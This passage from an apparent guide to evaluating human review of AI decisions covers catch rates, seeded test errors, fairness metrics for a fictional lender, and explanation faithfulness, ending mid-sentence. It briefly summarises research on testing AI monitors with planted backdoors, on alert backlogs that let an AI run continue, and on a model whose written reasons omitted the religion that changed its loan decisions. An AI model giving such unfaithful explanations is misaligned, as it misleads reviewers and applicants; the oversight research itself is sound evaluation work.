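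The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing that they expected to help. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, where the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy on the last ten equals the catch rate. The catch rate was 52% for physicians who answered first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap is only weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that answering first helps.

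The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice gave first answers that were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. Like the lender's reviewer, they had often reached the right answer and then given it up. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so they seem to have taken disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

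Real malfunctions are often subtler than an AI that gets everything wrong. The blocks also always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken. Performance on the last ten recordings may therefore reflect confusion about the mismatch as well as deference to the AI. The physicians also heard only a recording, without a patient to examine. But a gradual decline would probably be no easier to detect in a clinic, where each busy doctor sees only a small part of the AI's output.

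### The direction of the error

A single catch rate can also hide that reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one marked exercise each. The mark was always 5 out of 10, but some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that a colleague had given the mark or that an AI had.

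The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the deserved one. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, or 22% of the average error under the human label. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

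The 95% interval for lenient marks runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But Goulas and colleagues found a significant difference between the two effects in a combined analysis. The exercise came with a list showing which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the deserved mark. The experiment therefore measures willingness to correct a visible error rather than the ability to find one. It also measures the distance from the right mark, not the share of errors caught.

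The lender should also calculate separate catch rates for wrong rejections and wrong approvals, because wrong approvals cost more. The AI wrongly rejects 82 applicants and wrongly approves 68. If the reviewer's 32 corrections consisted of 24 wrong rejections and 8 wrong approvals, the catch rate would be 29% for wrong rejections but only 12% for wrong approvals.

### Seeded errors

A real lender can't calculate either rate from its own records because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. The records show the wrong approvals that reviewers missed and the wrong rejections they corrected, but not the rest of either group. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the evaluator knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

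Other industries already test their workers by mixing planted cases into real work. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto baggage screeners' live X-ray images, and US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the baggage screening example and proposes similar tests for AI companies, whose agents now write most of their code. An evaluator would plant flaws such as a hidden backdoor and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have already tested some of the monitors this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

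A seeded error should look like one the AI really makes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 images with projected weapons or bombs. The screeners judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with the item among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with the item in a bag. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the projected items, but they may have detected some of them by recognising the test.

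The AI's own past errors are probably the best source of test errors. The lender could take old applications that the AI got wrong and whose outcomes are known, change the names and dates, and put them back in the queue. If it has too few, it could alter a figure in a correct report. Asking the AI to make a mistake on purpose may not work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that the model used in its test refused to state a falsehood and sometimes explained why, which gave the test away. A program now inserts the errors after the model has replied.

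*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers, but its design is useful here too. The researchers made four copies of each paper. Three copies each contained four errors, one each in mathematics, numbers, citations and general content, at different levels of severity. The fourth was clean, so that they could count false alarms. The lender could likewise seed obvious, moderate and subtle errors in both directions. It could also include some correct but surprising outputs, such as a sound recommendation to approve someone with an unusual income, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

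The errors used to test reviewers should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and each was a piece of information he had deleted. People may not have the same weakness, but a loan officer would see nothing on the page to indicate that a debt was missing.

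**Frequency.** Rare errors are hard to catch partly because people who seldom see an error become less inclined to report one. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that airports project images of weapons partly to counter this, and also to give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Seeding errors therefore changes the behaviour being measured. If the lender seeds errors in 2% of its files, the overall error rate rises only from 15% to about 17%. For an AI that is 99% accurate, the same seeding would triple the error rate that reviewers see, and they would probably become more willing to object. That may be good for safety, but the measured catch rate would apply only while the seeding continued.

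The lender can't measure one officer's catch rate precisely with only a few seeded errors. An officer who gets one a week and catches 10 of 50 in a year has a catch rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. The lender can combine results across officers to judge the process, but it shouldn't rank its staff on individual rates this imprecise.

A seeded error must never determine the outcome for a real person. The safest test file is fictional, and the system blocks any decision on it from taking effect. If the lender alters the AI's output in a live application, it should hold the reviewer's decision, show the reviewer the correct output and ask for a new decision, without noticeably delaying the applicant. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of seeded files, and the lender should exclude those files from its business statistics and from any data used to train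 the AI. In a hospital, fake scans shouldn't delay urgent real ones.

The lender also has to decide when the test ends. Its officers might normally phone the applicant, which would expose the test if the applicant is fictitious. The lender could end the test when the officer asks to make the call, and count the request as a partial success if it concerned the seeded error.

**Reviewers who expect tests.** Telling staff that tests take place is fair, and they would probably find out anyway. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with seeded errors plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch real ones, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A reviewer might read more carefully, object more often to be safe, or look for signs of a planted file instead of signs of a bad loan. More frequent objections would raise the false override rate on the correct files. Evaluators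 can also compare catch rates soon after a test becomes known with those from quieter periods. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

He also proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded ones. Suppose that officers miss 40% of the lender's seeded errors, and a later expert check of a random sample finds that they missed 79% of the real ones, giving a ratio of about 2. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer shares the AI's blind spots, but unrealistically easy seeded errors would also raise the ratio. In either case, the 60% catch rate on seeded errors overstates the catch rate on real ones, which is 21%.

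A reviewer may also get help from another AI. In simulations for *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a current commercial model corrected every planted error in a draft when it also had the source document. If officers paste files into a chatbot, their catch rate partly measures the chatbot's performance. This is a problem only if the lender wants to know what its officers can do unaided, or if the officers aren't allowed to share the files.

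### Review time, queues and written reasons

Organisations that can't measure a catch rate often rely on indirect signs of careful review. The most common is review time, which is better at revealing bad reviews than at confirming good ones. An officer who approves a 20-page file in 15 seconds can't have read it, but one who spends half an hour on it may have been distracted, or may have read everything and still trusted the AI. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people in some conditions took much longer without consistently becoming more accurate. Evaluators should look at the fastest reviews as well as the median, because the median can look normal even if a third of the files get no attention.

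Queue length shows whether careful review is possible. If an officer receives 24 applications a day and needs half an hour for each, the officer can review only 16 in an eight-hour day. The officer must then let the queue grow by eight applications a day or cut the time for each to 20 minutes. Ghanem suggests tracking the number of waiting cases and comparing the median review time with the time available.

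Delay matters even more when an AI agent continues to act while it waits for review. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the action to an automatic alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reporting only the time to review would have made the response seem much faster than it was. A surge of alerts can also overwhelm reviewers. Staff at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI activity a week by hand. At that pace, 5,000 alerts would take nearly two years to clear, though the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

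Written reasons can show what a reviewer considered. Ghanem recommends auditing decision records for missing fields, but a complete record is weak evidence, because a reviewer can copy the AI's explanation or have a chatbot write one. It is more useful to check whether the reason contains a relevant fact that wasn't in the AI's report, and whether that fact is true. Officers at the Zhejiang lender added more value when their notes contained such information. Reasons for accepting the AI's output are also worth checking, because the accepted outputs contain the errors that reviewers missed.

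An evaluator who has some seeded errors can check whether officers who take longer or write more specific reasons catch more of those errors. If they don't, the lender has no basis for using time or reasons as a substitute for the catch rate.

### Beating the AI or not falling below the unaided human

A catch rate doesn't show how much error-catching is enough. Schlicker and colleagues name two standards for successful oversight: the team does better than the AI alone, or it does no worse than the person would have unaided. In their experiment, physicians using an AI that was 90% accurate scored 81%, so they failed the first standard. Once the AI deteriorated, they met the first standard by beating it in every block, but failed the second because they scored below the unaided physicians.

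The better the AI is, the harder it is for the team of reviewer and AI to outperform the AI alone. If the AI is always wrong, the reviewer only has to correct one output. When the AI is good, the team can easily match the unaided human, because the reviewer can accept every output. The lender's team meets both standards, even though the reviewer misses 118 of the AI's 150 errors.

Suppose a fault makes half of the lender's AI outputs wrong. If the false override rate stays at 3.5%, the team is more accurate than the AI alone when the reviewer catches more than 3.5% of the errors. Matching the reviewer's unaided accuracy of 78% would require catching about 60%. At the present catch rate of 21%, the team would be right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI alone and 78% for the reviewer alone.

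An organisation that keeps reviewers to improve everyday decisions should therefore require reviewers and the AI together to outperform the AI alone under normal conditions. One that keeps them to protect against malfunctions should test them with a deliberately degraded AI and require them to do at least as well as they would unaided. The lender can run this second test on old applications, reversing the AI's output on half of them.

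## Measuring the fairness of the final decision

Group fairness measures compare how often a system decides in favour of people in different groups, and how often it gets their cases wrong. Researchers usually apply them to the AI alone. In a human-in-the-loop system, evaluators also have to apply them to the final decision, because a reviewer can remove a disparity in the AI's output or add a new one.

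### Five measures and the complaints behind them

The selection rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by another group's. The fictional lender's team approves 434 of 600 applicants in group A (72.3%) and 178 of 400 in group B (44.5%), so the ratio is 0.62. This metric suits a complaint that a group as a whole gets too few of the loans. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe a common rule of thumb, from US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as unacceptable. They warn that the rule may not suit other countries.

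Evaluators can calculate the ratio of two groups' approval rates without knowing which decisions were correct, which makes it popular but limits what it can show. If 70% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B qualified for a loan, a lender that decided every case correctly would have a ratio of 0.71 and fail the 80% rule, which requires at least 0.8.

Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates among people with the same relevant qualifications. It is relevant when a rejected applicant complains that the lender approves people in the other group with similar finances. Suppose the team approves 340 of 400 higher earners in group A and 120 of 150 in group B. Among lower earners, it approves 94 of 200 in group A and 58 of 250 in group B. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.94 among higher earners and 0.49 among lower earners, so the lender knows to look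 for the problem in its decisions about lower earners.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) made a similar comparison using confidential data on mortgage applications, which included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that don't use race. Risk factors such as credit scores explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and unobserved risk factors explained at least part of it. The result of this kind of comparison depends on which qualifications the evaluator holds constant. If past discrimination lowered some people's credit scores, comparing only people with equal scores will hide its effect.

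The true positive gap is the difference between groups in the share of deserving people who get the favourable decision. The team approves 93.8% of the applicants who would repay in group A and 74.0% in group B, a gap of about 20 percentage points. Creditworthy people whom the lender turned away would have grounds to complain. Researchers call a gap of zero "equality of opportunity".

Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. In lending, this means a group can also complain if the lender approves a larger share of the applicants who would default in the other group than in its own.

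Equal predictive value means that a favourable decision is equally reliable in each group. In lending, for example, the same share of approved borrowers would repay in every group. This might matter to an investor who buys the loans, or to a group whose approved members repay more often than everyone else's, since their higher repayment rate can be a sign that the lender holds the group to a higher standard.

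| | AI alone | Reviewer alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 69.0%, 48.0% | 74.0%, 43.0% | 72.3%, 44.5% |
| Selection rate ratio | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 90.0%, 80.0% | 90.0%, 65.0% | 93.8%, 74.0% |
| True positive gap | 10 points | 25 points | 20 points |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20.0%, 16.0% | 36.7%, 21.0% | 22.2%, 15.0% |
| False positive gap | 4 points | 16 points | 7 points |
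| Approved borrowers who repay, A and B | 91.3%, 83.3% | 85.1%, 75.6% | 90.8%, 83.1% |
| Predictive value gap | 8 points | 10 points | 8 points |

On selection rates and both error rates, the team is fairer than the unaided reviewer but less fair than the AI alone, so whether it counts as fairer depends on the baseline. For a lender whose officers used to decide alone, introducing the AI narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 25 points to 20. An applicant in group B could correctly object that the gap would be 10 points if the officers did not change the AI's decisions.

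Predictive value is nearly the same for the AI and the team. By this measure, group A could argue that it is held to a higher standard, because its approved borrowers repay more often than group B's. But the lender rejects a much larger share of creditworthy applicants in group B than in group A. Different base rates of repayment can produce this pattern even if the lender treats both groups the same.

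Evaluators sometimes merge the two error rates into one number, which can mislead. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, give a formula for equalised odds that adds each group's true positive rate to its true negative rate (for the lender, the share of would-be defaulters it rejects) and subtracts one group's total from the other's. Gaps in opposite directions then offset each other. The lender's unaided reviewer would score 9 points and the team 13, so the reviewer would look fairer even though both of the reviewer's gaps are larger. Reporting the two gaps separately is safer.

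### How overrides widened the gap

The AI's true positive gap is 10 points and the team's is about 20, so the reviewer's overrides must have added about 10 points. Suppose the lender's records show the following overrides for applicants who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants the AI rejects | 42 | 40 |
| Of these, the reviewer approves | 18 (43%) | 4 (10%) |
| Good applicants the AI approves | 378 | 160 |
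| Of these, the reviewer rejects | 2 (0.5%) | 16 (10%) |

The new wrong rejections add 7.5 points to the gap, because the 16 people in group B are 8.0% of its good applicants and the 2 in group A are only 0.5%. The difference in rescues adds only 2.3 points, although it looks worse. The 18 people rescued in group A are 4.3% of its good applicants, and the 4 in group B are 2.0%. So about three-quarters of the widening comes from creditworthy people in group B who were rejected after the AI had approved them. An evaluator who compared only catch rates between the groups would miss most of the problem.

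The widening has a 95% interval from about 5 to 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewer's overrides raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Evaluators should therefore calculate the catch rate and the false override rate for each group, even when the overall figures show little change. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and these rates would be a good start.

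The counts don't show why the reviewer treated the groups differently, and the cause need not be open prejudice. Green and Chen (2019) provided early evidence on this in *Disparate Interactions*. They asked 554 people recruited online to predict how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, and showed a randomly chosen group of participants an algorithm's risk score. When the score was higher than the average unaided prediction, participants who saw it moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. They also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% with white defendants.

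When Green and Chen controlled for other features of the cases, they found no significant association between race and these departures from the score. The departures were associated with prior arrests and convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average. The score already included these records, so participants were in effect counting them twice. The lender's reviewer could make the same mistake by marking down applicants in group B for short credit histories that the AI has already penalised.

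Green and Chen's participants weren't judges, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe related evidence from real courts in a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of a sentencing tool in Virginia. The study found that race predicted when judges departed from the tool's advice, and that these departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

### Why the measures conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who didn't reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts the reply from the tool's makers that a given score meant "roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". ProPublica's complaint is one that a defendant who wouldn't reoffend would make. The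 makers' answer would matter more to a judge, who needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the same data. The proof takes only a few steps, which are easiest to follow with loans. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $TPR$ and $FPR$ its true and false positive rates, and $PPV$ the share of its approved applicants who repay. Out of $n$ applicants, the lender approves $n\,p\,TPR$ who will repay and $n(1-p)\,FPR$ who will default. Dividing the number who default by the number who repay gives

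$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV} = \frac{(1-p)\,FPR}{p\,TPR}$$

and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot TPR$$

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, the identity implies that their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are when the lender approves nobody who would default or nobody who would repay.

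Suppose the lender wants 90% of its approved borrowers in each group to repay, and wants to approve 85% of the good applicants in each. In group A, it approves 357 of the 420 good applicants. A 90% repayment rate means one default for every nine borrowers who repay, so the lender must also approve about 40 of the 180 applicants who would default, a false positive rate of 22%. In group B, it approves 170 good applicants and therefore about 19 of the 200 who would default, a rate of 9%. However careful the AI and the reviewer are, they cannot meet both targets and also make the false positive rates equal.

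In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found that the tool had roughly equal predictive value for both groups at the usual cut-offs. Because the groups reoffended at different rates, this meant that the tool's error rates had to differ between them.

Equal selection rates conflict with equalised odds in a similar way. A group's selection rate is $p\,TPR + (1-p)\,FPR$, so if both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by

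$$(p_A - p_B)(TPR - FPR)$$

If the lender approved 90% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones in both groups, it would approve 69% of group A and 55% of group B. The ratio of these approval rates is just under 0.8, so the lender would narrowly fail the 80% rule despite having identical error rates in both groups. When base rates differ, a lender with identical error rates can approve both groups at the same rate only if it approves good and bad applicants equally often, and its decisions would then be unrelated to whether applicants repay.

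Evaluators therefore have to choose which complaint matters most, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The choice should depend partly on who is harmed by each kind of error. A false positive that wrongly labels a defendant "high-risk" harms the defendant, while one that leads to a bad loan costs the lender money. For the fictional lender, the true positive gap is probably the best main measure, because wrongful rejections harm the applicants.

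*Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. One reason for caution is that the rate depends on who applies. Suppose 200 more people in group A who had no realistic chance of repaying applied, and the team rejected them all. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 22% to 11%, even though the decisions about everyone else had not changed.

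Reviewers may also have to apply a standard that no statistic captures. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a reviewer who must protect job candidates' fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act would not have to follow the fairness statistic chosen by the AI's provider. It says the reviewer should instead consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

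### What remains of the trade-off with accuracy

Chouldechova's identity shows that fairness measures conflict with each other when base rates differ, but not that a fairer system must be less accurate. An organisation has to trade accuracy against fairness only after it has removed the errors that harm both, which the lender has not done.

For example, the lender could let reviewers turn the AI's rejections into approvals but not its approvals into rejections. This rule treats both groups alike. It would prevent all 18 of the reviewer's new wrong rejections but also block 10 correct rejections of applicants who would have defaulted. The team would make 860 right decisions instead of 852, and the true positive gap would shrink from 20 points to 12. The lender would also make 10 more bad loans, so the rule saves money only if a bad loan costs less than 1.8 times as much as a lost customer.

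Meeting the 80% rule would reduce accuracy. On its own, the AI would have to approve 29 more applicants in group B, but only 40 of the 208 applicants it rejects in that group would repay. If it chose the 29 at random, about 23 would default, and overall accuracy would fall by nearly two percentage points. Choosing the applicants most likely to repay would make the drop smaller. The lender could also meet the rule by rejecting more people in group A, but that would not help anyone in group B.

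Real decisions often leave room for improvement on both counts. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an algorithm that replaced judges' bail decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. Once such gains are exhausted, an organisation has to decide how much to give up on other measures for fairer decisions, as part of its overall judgement of the system.

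### Studies of bias in final decisions

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the European Commission experiment in which professionals followed fair and discriminatory AI equally often. The Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed, either at adding up numbers or at paying back money in a trust game. About a third decided without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest had a "fair" AI that didn't. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

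Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. So human review failed to stop the AI's bias, even after a warning.

However, even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They absorbed some of the AI's bias while ignoring much of its advice, and their own stated preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. Most would have earned more by following either AI completely.

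There was some trade-off between fairness and accuracy in the AI's output, as the fair AI was about 85% accurate and the generic one 91% to 92%. Little of that difference can have reached the professionals' final decisions, because they earned no more with an AI than without one. The fair AI was fair only in that it didn't use gender or nationality as inputs, and an AI can still produce unequal outcomes through related information such as income.

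Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates, and recruiters could look at the list or skip it before searching the CV database themselves. The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 and compares the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
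|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.85 |

Here the team was fairer than both of its members, unlike at the fictional lender. But Jobindex didn't assign jobs at random. Recruiters chose when to look at the AI's list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters looked at the list and 0.70 on all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they didn't. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted, and the difference between the two groups of recruiters was only 0.04. The paper's text gives the latter difference as 0.063, which matches a different comparison, so its claim of statistical significance is also doubtful.

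The study provides better evidence that recruiters corrected some of the AI's imbalance. The ratio was 0.79 when they chose from the AI's own list, compared with 0.70 for its unreviewed top suggestions. More balanced lists drew slightly more positive responses from candidates, so there was no sign that balance reduced quality, though the relationship was very weak.

Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity, but their main figures compare contacted candidates with everyone who had a CV available, so they are close to plain selection rate ratios. The ratio varied widely by occupation and was 0.59 for electricians, 1.39 for executives and 0.73 in childcare, where women had submitted 64% of the CVs. The study can't measure a gap in true positive rates, because Jobindex doesn't know which candidates were the right ones to contact or whom employers hired.

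*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describing the same possible heart problem. After advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, the physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Because the gains were about equal, the gap stayed at about 15 points. The researchers reasonably describe this as an improvement that didn't worsen bias, but an evaluator who reported only the equal gains would leave out the remaining gap. With one case and 25 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate change in the gap.

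### Small groups and missing data

Small samples can create the appearance of bias, or of its removal. Daish and colleagues asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole to invented candidates with criminal histories drawn from the COMPAS data. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with simulated AI advice, and 32 with that advice and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 19 with advice, and 14 with both advice and the chart. The researchers concluded that explanations of bias make decisions fairer.

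But they ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so chance differences couldn't cancel out. Someone who flips a fair coin to decide on each of four Black and four white candidates will have a gap of 27 points on average. With eight of each, the average is 20 points, and with sixteen of each it is 14. Unbiased coin-flippers would therefore have produced almost exactly the reported results. The researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of cases, but the match is so close that the decline is no evidence of reduced bias. They could have avoided the problem by giving participants the same number of cases in each condition.

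The same problem affects any small group of decision subjects. If the lender had a third group with only 20 good applicants and approved 15 of them, its true positive rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%. The lender could tell that this group fared worse than group A, but not whether it fared much better or much worse than group B. Groups defined by several traits, such as older women in group B, get small quickly. Evaluators can pool several months of decisions. They should report intervals and shouldn't treat the lack of a significant gap as evidence of fairness.

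Many organisations don't record group membership. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so that recruiters couldn't take it into account, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names. Their method labelled 94.5% of people and was about 99% accurate on those. They found the same trends when they used only CVs with self-reported gender. But they warn that such methods may misclassify people from some cultural backgrounds more often than others.

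Less visible characteristics are usually harder to infer, and random mistakes make disparities look smaller. If the fictional lender recorded the wrong group for 10% of the good applicants in each group, the team's true positive gap would look like 15 points instead of 20. Non-random mistakes could make the gap look larger or smaller. An evaluator can check the inference method on a sample of people who have stated their group, without showing that information to the reviewers.

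A real lender also can't calculate the true positive gap, because the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing. But it can randomise which applications come with the AI's advice, as in the Dane County trial, and compare the results with and without advice in each group. With the fictional lender's figures, the advice would lead to 16 more good approvals in group A and 18 more in group B for every 1,000 applications. The lender would then know how much the advice helped each group, but not how large the remaining gap was.

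### Perceived fairness and appeals

People's opinions of a system's fairness are a poor guide to its measured disparities. Green and Chen asked participants to rate the fairness of the risk score after seeing it applied to 25 defendants. The ratings were not significantly related to the difference in the score's false positive rates for the Black and white defendants each participant had seen. That isn't surprising, because 25 cases are too few to reveal most disparities, but a reviewer or applicant often sees no more than that.

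Perceptions also vary between studies of similar decisions. Kaya and Bogers review one study in which people considered AI fairer than humans at judging job applications, and another in which applicants considered AI screening of CVs less fair. Such surveys can show an organisation whether people will accept its process, but not whether the process treats groups equally.

Fairness can also mean that someone is accountable for the decision and will listen to the person it affects. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness with human intervention in automated decisions. An applicant may reasonably value a chance to explain an unusual income even if the lender's decision stays the same, but none of the group measures would capture this.

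Evaluators can measure access to appeal separately, by recording how many people in each group appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed. The success rate alone is misleading. The lender's team wrongly rejects 26 good applicants in group A and 52 in group B. Suppose 15 of them appeal in group A and 12 succeed, while 5 appeal in group B and 4 succeed. The success rate is 80% in both groups, but appeals correct 46% of the wrong rejections in group A and only 8% in group B, and the true positive gap grows slightly, from 20 points to 21. The lender could look for this problem by having an independent officer re-examine a random sample of rejections in each group, including those never appealed.

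## Measuring transparency

A system can be transparent in four ways, and each needs its own test. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. A reviewer understands the model if they can predict what it will do. The reasons given to a person affected by a decision are usable if acting on them could change the decision. A decision is traceable if an auditor can reconstruct it from the records.

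Suppose the fictional lender's AI recommends rejecting an applicant and cites her debt as the reason. Even if debt did drive the output, the loan officer may still not know when the AI makes mistakes, and the applicant may not learn that her short job history would have ruled her out anyway.

### Deletion tests of faithfulness

Many explanation methods give each input a score for how much it affected the output. In a deletion test, an evaluator removes the inputs with the highest scores, runs the model again and compares the change in output with the change from removing the same number of inputs chosen at random. Since most models need a value for every input, "removing" one usually means replacing it with a filler, such as zero or the average.

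Suppose the lender's AI gives an applicant a 70% chance of defaulting, and the explanation highlights debt and missed payments. The evaluator replaces both with the average applicant's values, and the chance falls by 32 points, to 38%. When the evaluator instead replaces two randomly chosen inputs, the chance changes by an average of 5 points over 100 trials. The explanation has therefore identified inputs that matter to the prediction. Without the random comparison, the evaluator couldn't tell whether 32 points was a lot, because some models' predictions change sharply when any input changes.

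The evaluator can also do the reverse and replace everything except debt and missed payments. If the chance stays near 70%, those two inputs are enough to produce the output. The drop when the top inputs are replaced is usually called "comprehensiveness", and the drop when only they remain is called "sufficiency" (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). For images, evaluators replace more and more pixels and plot the model's score after each step. The deletion score is the area under that curve (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). A smaller area is better because it means the score fell sooner.

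The result depends heavily on the filler, even for a simple model. Suppose a credit score adds 2 points for each year in the current job and 1 point for each $1,000 of monthly income. An applicant has three years in the job and earns $8,000 a month. If the filler is zero, removing income lowers the score by 8 points and removing the job lowers it by 6, so income looks more important. If the filler is the average applicant, with one year and $7,000, removing the job lowers the score by 4 points and removing income by only 1. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the best-scoring explanation method for a linear model changes with the filler. They also compared more than 15 methods on an image-recognition model, and changing only the filler changed the ranking.

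Replacing inputs also creates cases unlike any the model has seen, such as an applicant with no debt and ten missed payments, and the model may behave oddly on them. Picard and colleagues found that fillers which removed more information produced less natural images. Evaluators should remove related inputs together, because if the lender's AI receives both monthly and annual income, removing only one may change nothing.

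A good score on a faithfulness metric is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd explanation method that beat leading ones on existing metrics, and notes that faithfulness metrics often rank methods differently. An explanation is probably wrong if it scores no better than a random choice of inputs with several different fillers, but one that scores better could still be misleading.

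### When the AI explains itself in words

When a language model explains a decision in writing, there are no importance scores to test. Evaluators instead change one fact in the input, then check whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One test added a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision flipped between versions of an application, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as too high in one and acceptable in the other. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect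 that religion affected the decision.

Counting omissions isn't enough, because a model could avoid them by mentioning everything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a score that avoids this, the correlation between whether a fact changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose the lender runs 200 paired tests. The added fact changes 40 decisions, and the explanation mentions it in 30 of those and in 40 of the other 160. The correlation is

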